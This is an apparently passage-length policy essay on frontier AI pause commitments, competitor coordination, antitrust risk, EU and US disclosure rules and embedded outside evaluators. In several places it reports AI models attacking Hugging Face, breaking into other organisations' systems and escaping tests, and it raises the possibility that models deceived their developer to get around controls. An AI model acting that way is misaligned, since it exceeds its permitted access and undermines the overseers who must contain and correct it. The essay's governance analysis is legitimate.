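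| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Yes, until it matches or exceeds their protection | How well each rival's safeguards work, including on unreleased models |
| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | Not necessarily, but it must make a significant effort | How the protection works and what it costs |

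A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. In November, Anthropic declared that threshold met because of the models it expected to build, so it may soon have a highly capable model. If it were also clearly ahead of its competitors at that point, it would have to delay until it could make the safety argument.

Anthropic probably can't show that it is clearly ahead of its competitors. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI was starting to help build its successors "across the industry", which suggests that other developers may be close.

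The commitment about careful competitors is hard to trigger because it requires strong evidence that all of them are careful. If Anthropic had four competitors and were 80% sure that each was careful, it would be only about 41% sure that all four were, assuming independence. Even 80% would be a high estimate, given that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

Neither promise of delay applies when a rival is both close and careless. This corresponds to the case in the example where B continues and A's best choice is to continue too. The position is consistent, but it means Anthropic has not promised to delay in the race it considers most dangerous. It does say it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

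Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in. It can see its competitors' released models and published test results, but not what they are training. Anthropic also judges the evidence for itself, and a company that wants to continue training has an interest in concluding that a rival is close behind. A competitor with the same policy would have just as much trouble assessing Anthropic, which redacts important evidence from its own reports.

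### OpenAI's lone pauses and its old promise

OpenAI paused alone twice in 2026. Axios reported that, days before OpenAI announced the August pause, Anthropic had said its own safeguards, if followed, made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests, though without breaking out of their isolation. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

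OpenAI's two pauses show that a company can stop without knowing what its rivals will do. But both were short, and OpenAI still released Astra in early September, so they are a weak test of the argument that if one company pauses alone, a less careful one will take over. A six-month pause would have been a much better test.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as an example of what would trigger this commitment.

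In the example, this is what B should do if it cares only about safety. But OpenAI would have to accept that a rival was ahead, close to AGI and trustworthy. The Charter leaves all this to OpenAI's judgement, and the company seems never to have invoked the promise. The merger talks with Anthropic in November 2023 might have had a similar effect, but they resulted from a fight over OpenAI's leadership.

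### From a letter to talk of a joint pause

In July 2026, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that 1,171 of them have signed. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories don't commit themselves or their employers to slowing down.

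Amodei signed the request, as did Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki, who divide up OpenAI's research computing. They are among the few people who could hold back a training run themselves, and they endorsed a statement that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

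Anthropic and OpenAI officially backed the letter, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg opposed its approach and called centralised control the greater danger, although Meta's AI chief scientist had signed.

In an essay on 12 September, Amodei called for slower progress, and Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed its direction within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). That month Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. No such agreement has become public, and OpenAI paused on its own in September.

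The executives may not all have meant the same thing. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and in November he called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and he wants limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He also thinks that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which is the two-company problem applied to countries.

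Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued that Anthropic shouldn't be trusted to set the pace of the race because it was winning and preparing to sell shares. A joint slowdown could preserve the leader's advantage. That is a good reason to have somebody else write the terms, but it doesn't show that going slower would be less safe. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their proposal was a bid to capture the regulators.

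### Perplexity as a shared threshold

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* had already called for leading labs to agree on safety principles. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits, which could change over time, on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards at each agreed capability threshold before going further.

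OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold. It has published the history of its own scores to encourage others to publish theirs. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. In the earlier example, ten times the training compute reduced the loss from 1.94 to 1.86, so perplexity would fall from about 7.0 to 6.4.

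A big advantage of a perplexity threshold is that companies can forecast loss before a run starts much better than they can forecast dangerous abilities. If they agreed on a threshold, a company could know before pre-training that its planned run would probably cross it, and would have to make its safety case before starting, when few existing rules apply.

But perplexity misses most of what RL adds, so a company could stay within the limit during pre-training and then use RL to make the model far more dangerous. The scores also depend on the text and on how a company divides it into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 500. One splits the passage into 250 tokens, which gives a loss of 2.0 per token and a perplexity of 7.4. The other splits it into 200 tokens, which gives a loss of 2.5 per token and a perplexity of 12.2. To compare results, companies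 would need to use the same text and measure loss per character, or something similar.

OpenAI wants the first safety check to cover how well people can monitor a model. It hasn't specified the first threshold or what would count as passing, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a partly AI-written summary. Downes (2026), a writer on education and technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair until somebody sets the numbers, because a threshold without a figure can't stop a training run.

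### Could a company check what its rivals are doing?

A joint pause would work only if each company could tell whether the others had stopped. An outsider might estimate from a data centre's electricity use whether its chips are busy, but not what they are doing. Reinforcement learning is particularly easy to hide because most of the computation goes into running the model, which is also what happens when the company serves customers.

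Perplexity would be easier to check, because an outside tester could run a finished model on unpublished text without learning how the company had trained it. However, the tester could only measure models that the company handed over, and the models that matter most for a pause are still in training.

Amodei proposes putting outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's, so they can examine training methods as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this on its own and has begun working with such evaluators. If its rivals did the same, the evaluators could confirm a pause without the companies showing each other their secrets. They could also tell Anthropic whether a rival's safety measures were strong enough to trigger Anthropic's promise to delay, if the rival let them share that conclusion.

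At least one leading company has said it expects to slow or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably do the same, as quoted in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of the reasons for them. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement to halt development is a hard case, according to Lawfare.

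Good intentions aren't a sufficient defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended as necessary for public safety. AI companies would have a better argument for agreeing on a narrow safety standard than for agreeing to stop training for six months.

A company that decides to pause on its own hasn't made an agreement, so OpenAI's pauses carry little antitrust risk. Anthropic's promises also carry little risk, as long as it judges its rivals from the outside. The July letter is fairly safe too, because American law generally protects joint appeals to the government. The Charter promise is riskier, because two competitors would be agreeing that one of them should stop competing. If they merged instead, regulators could challenge the merger. The risk from shared perplexity thresholds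 would depend on the details, especially on whether companies had to stop at a threshold or only publish their evidence.

Altman's joint pause carries the most legal risk. Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that both remarks appear in a lawsuit four consumers filed in September against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. The consumers allege, based on public statements, that the companies agreed to slow AI development. Similar statements on the same day don't by themselves prove an agreement, but they give the plaintiffs a starting point.

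The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already allows more joint safety work than the dispute over an exemption suggests.

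It is unclear, though, how far competitors may lawfully cooperate. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) recounts that the government withdrew its general guidelines on such cooperation at the end of the Biden administration. In 2026 regulators were asking the public what should replace them. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure what they could lawfully tell each other, even about outsiders trying to copy their models.

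Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. A favourable answer would make a joint pause much safer, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses.

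## What do governments, outside assessors and the public learn, and when?

AI companies know very little about each other's training runs, and governments don't know much more. The European Union requires developers to report their largest models early, sometimes before training starts. Most other disclosure requirements apply only once the developer's staff start using a model, the developer releases it, or something goes wrong.

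### Europe's early notice

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), unless the developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will, whichever comes first.

Frontier developers know this well in advance. Take the middle of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5's cluster, 63,000 H100 chips. Each can do about 10^15 operations a second at best. If the run achieves 40% of that, it uses

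63,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP a day.

The training run passes 10^25 floating-point operations on its fifth day and ends after 122 days at about 2.7 × 10^26. Anyone planning such a run knows that it will cross the threshold. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, developers should estimate the total compute before a large pre-training run begins.

The Commission may therefore hear of a run before anyone else outside the company and its suppliers. But the notice only has to show that the model meets or will meet the threshold. The developer doesn't have to forecast what the model will be able to do, or wait for a reply. The Act calls for notice "without delay", but a company that decided a run's size on 1 June and began training on 8 June would still meet the two-week limit if it notified the Commission on 15 June.

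The notice also doesn't cover some of the riskiest work. The guidelines treat later training by the same developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a developer doesn't have to give new notice of a reinforcement learning (RL) run on a model the Commission already knows about, however large the run is. A developer may never have to report a research model it doesn't intend to offer in Europe, such as the one that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

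### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's Code of Practice, also from July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

A company that signs must have a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and must show it to the Commission's AI Office. It should run lighter tests at set points during development, and can define those points by training compute. It also promises to go ahead with development only if it finds the risks acceptable, but it doesn't need the AI Office to agree with that judgement.

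The most informative document is the Model Report, which covers the company's risk assessment, its safeguards and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office normally receives it by the time the model is released, so officials first read the full argument at about the same time as customers can start using the model. OpenAI says it will update a report if further training materially changes what the model can do. It also says it will consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, but may skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

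The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, about what it would cost to leave 100,000 rented chips idle for ten months.

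### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for any later RL. The run in the example would reach that figure on day 46. Most of the law's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

These large developers must publish a safety framework, and must publish and explain any material change to it within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators in those assessments. They do not have to disclose an upcoming training run in either document.

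California learns something about unreleased models from confidential summaries. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Suppose a company sends a summary on 31 October, lets its staff use a new model from 1 November and releases it on 15 January. The next summary isn't due until 31 January, so the public could have the model before the state reads about the risks of using it internally.

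Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the definition requires harm to people or a catastrophe, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. The attack would still qualify if the models deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, if this demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, and if it happened outside a test designed to bring out such deception. OpenAI could argue that the attack fails the last condition because it happened during a hacking test, but the state could reply that the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI.

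SB 53's fines are also small, at no more than $1 million per violation. Using 100,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour costs that much every five hours.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing amendments that replaced much of the text and removed the ban. The amended law closely follows California's and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services where large developers must register. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

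### The federal rule on planned runs

For about 15 months the American government had a policy on planned training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or intended to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The companies had to describe their plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly and having them cover activity planned for the next six months.

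President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The order would have let officials ask questions about a run months in advance, but it gave them no power to refuse one.

| Stage | What developers must disclose now | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering chips | Nothing about the models they will train, though listed companies disclose large commitments | Investors |
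| Planning or starting pre-training | Notice that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP | European Commission |
| Further RL | Usually no new notice | Nobody outside |
| Internal use | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, usually quarterly | California |
| Release | A Model Report in Europe, a public report in California | AI Office, the public |
| After a qualifying incident | A report within 2 to 15 days under the European code, or within 15 days in California (24 hours if lives are in danger) | AI Office, California |

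### Does Europe's research exemption cover training?

The European rules are now facing their first serious test. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents after their models broke into other organisations' systems. The office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's first requests went to providers of the world's most advanced models. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, and asked whether models run in environments they can't escape.

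Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It also wanted to know whether the models had attacked any organisation based in the EU.

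The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because both companies' models escaped during tests. The Act excludes "research, testing or development activity" before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over such tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

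The text gives the Commission some support. It requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, as well as its sale and use. The exclusion also doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, but the attack on Hugging Face is hard to call a real-world test because nobody meant the agents to leave the laboratory.

One way to reconcile the two provisions is to read the exemption as covering only models that never reach the market, so that a developer that sells a model must answer for how it built it. The Commission would then have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, than over OpenAI's unreleased research model, provided OpenAI was already offering Sol in Europe. The companies could also object that the attack happened in July, before the Commission could impose fines, although their duties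 under the Act had applied since August 2025.

If the lawyers' broad reading of the exemption wins, the Commission will be notified of a large training run near its start but have very little authority over it until release. If the Commission's reading wins, it could ask how a company contained and monitored a model during an RL run, at least when the company later sold that model.

### Protection for employees who report

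Since officials hear so little during training, they may depend on staff to tell them about a dangerous run. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who uses it a monthly update, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

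SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who keeps a pre-training run going might not qualify, though other California laws protect people who report illegal conduct. SB 53 also doesn't protect employees for telling a newspaper. New York's Act adds no protection for whistleblowers, so they must rely on the state's general employment law.

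The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office runs a confidential channel for reports. The directive's protection works through the national laws of EU countries, so it is less certain how much it helps a researcher in San Francisco.

Anthropic goes further than the law requires by promising not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. It also promises to protect staff from retaliation if they report a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy. But a training run could be reckless without breaching the policy, which doesn't require a report before training starts.

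### Anthropic's outside reviewers

Under its policy, Anthropic gives outside reviewers everything in its Risk Reports except what it must withhold to obey the law or preserve its legal rights. It may redact the public version to comply with the law or to protect privacy, public safety or trade secrets, including its training methods. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason.

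The outside reviewers then comment publicly on Anthropic's reasoning and on whether its redactions are reasonable. They can criticise the company, including its conduct during the review, but can't publish confidential details such as a model's design, cost or size. The public can learn whether a well-informed outsider agrees with Anthropic, but can't check why. Readers of METR's November assessment of research acceleration were in this position because Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence.

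Anthropic must arrange a review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) requests one, though that review may be private. Otherwise, it must arrange one only when a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each judge a report to be significantly redacted. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income.

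The timing is a bigger weakness. If the board and trust receive a report on 1 June, the reviewers must have it by 8 June, and Anthropic will ask them to publish their comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will already have approved the report and any accompanying development plans, so a critical review would come too late to change that decision, though it could change the next one. Anthropic says it will try to work towards finishing the review before the board and trust consider the report.

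### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Until recently, outside testers mostly saw a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so such tests couldn't have caught it. Testers also had limited freedom to publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it needed OpenAI's communications and legal team to review and approve its post.

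Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from cases it noted in the report.

In September, after Anthropic promised embedded evaluators the same access as employees, Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI published principles for outside assessors ten days later, which included time for the company to fix problems before anyone published them. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

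METR's assignment is the closest to a training decision. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest RL run to date, including problems that its own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can test saved copies of the model and read records of what the model did during training. If METR does this during the run, its findings could reach the people deciding whether to continue. That would be new, though METR has no power to stop the run.

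Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developer's controls, and whether monitors would detect such attempts. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

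Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only. They can also read safety cases and many transcripts from earlier training runs and tests. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

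OpenAI may also redact confidential information from Transluce's report, and Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. The public will therefore learn nothing from this pilot about a dangerous model that OpenAI doesn't release. But the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) will receive the complete findings, which could help it considerably because its members are part-time and otherwise get most of their information from the managers they oversee.

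Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. This makes it harder to find out who decided what, because an outsider would probably learn who approved a run, or who objected, by talking to staff. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

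Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Mowshowitz agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge, but considers the partners credible and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. Both judgements seem right. OpenAI and Transluce intend to agree on broader access in early 2027, and Transluce's list of refused requests should show how much OpenAI held back the first time.

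More companies may soon have outsiders checking them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) described it as a continuation of self-regulation. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by 31 January. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company could keep its promise to hire auditors by signing a contract, then start several large training runs before they reported anything.

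### Can any authority refuse a run?

No law in the United States or the European Union lets an authority block a frontier training run in advance on the grounds that the model might be dangerous. The European Commission can be notified of a run, but the developer doesn't need its permission. California collects documents, and New York will soon do the same. China reviews many AI services before they reach the public, but its main rules on generative AI exempt systems that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public.

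Authorities can delay training indirectly. A court could impose conditions on OpenAI's training if California wins its lawsuit. Local officials can refuse permits for a data centre, though they usually decide on grounds such as land, noise and electricity, years before anyone knows which models it will train.

The European Commission's power to restrict sales in Europe probably gives developers their best reason to consider a regulator's view before a training run, because a model they might not be able to sell there is less worth training. This power deters a company much less if it wants the model mainly to speed up its own research, since it can do that without selling the model.
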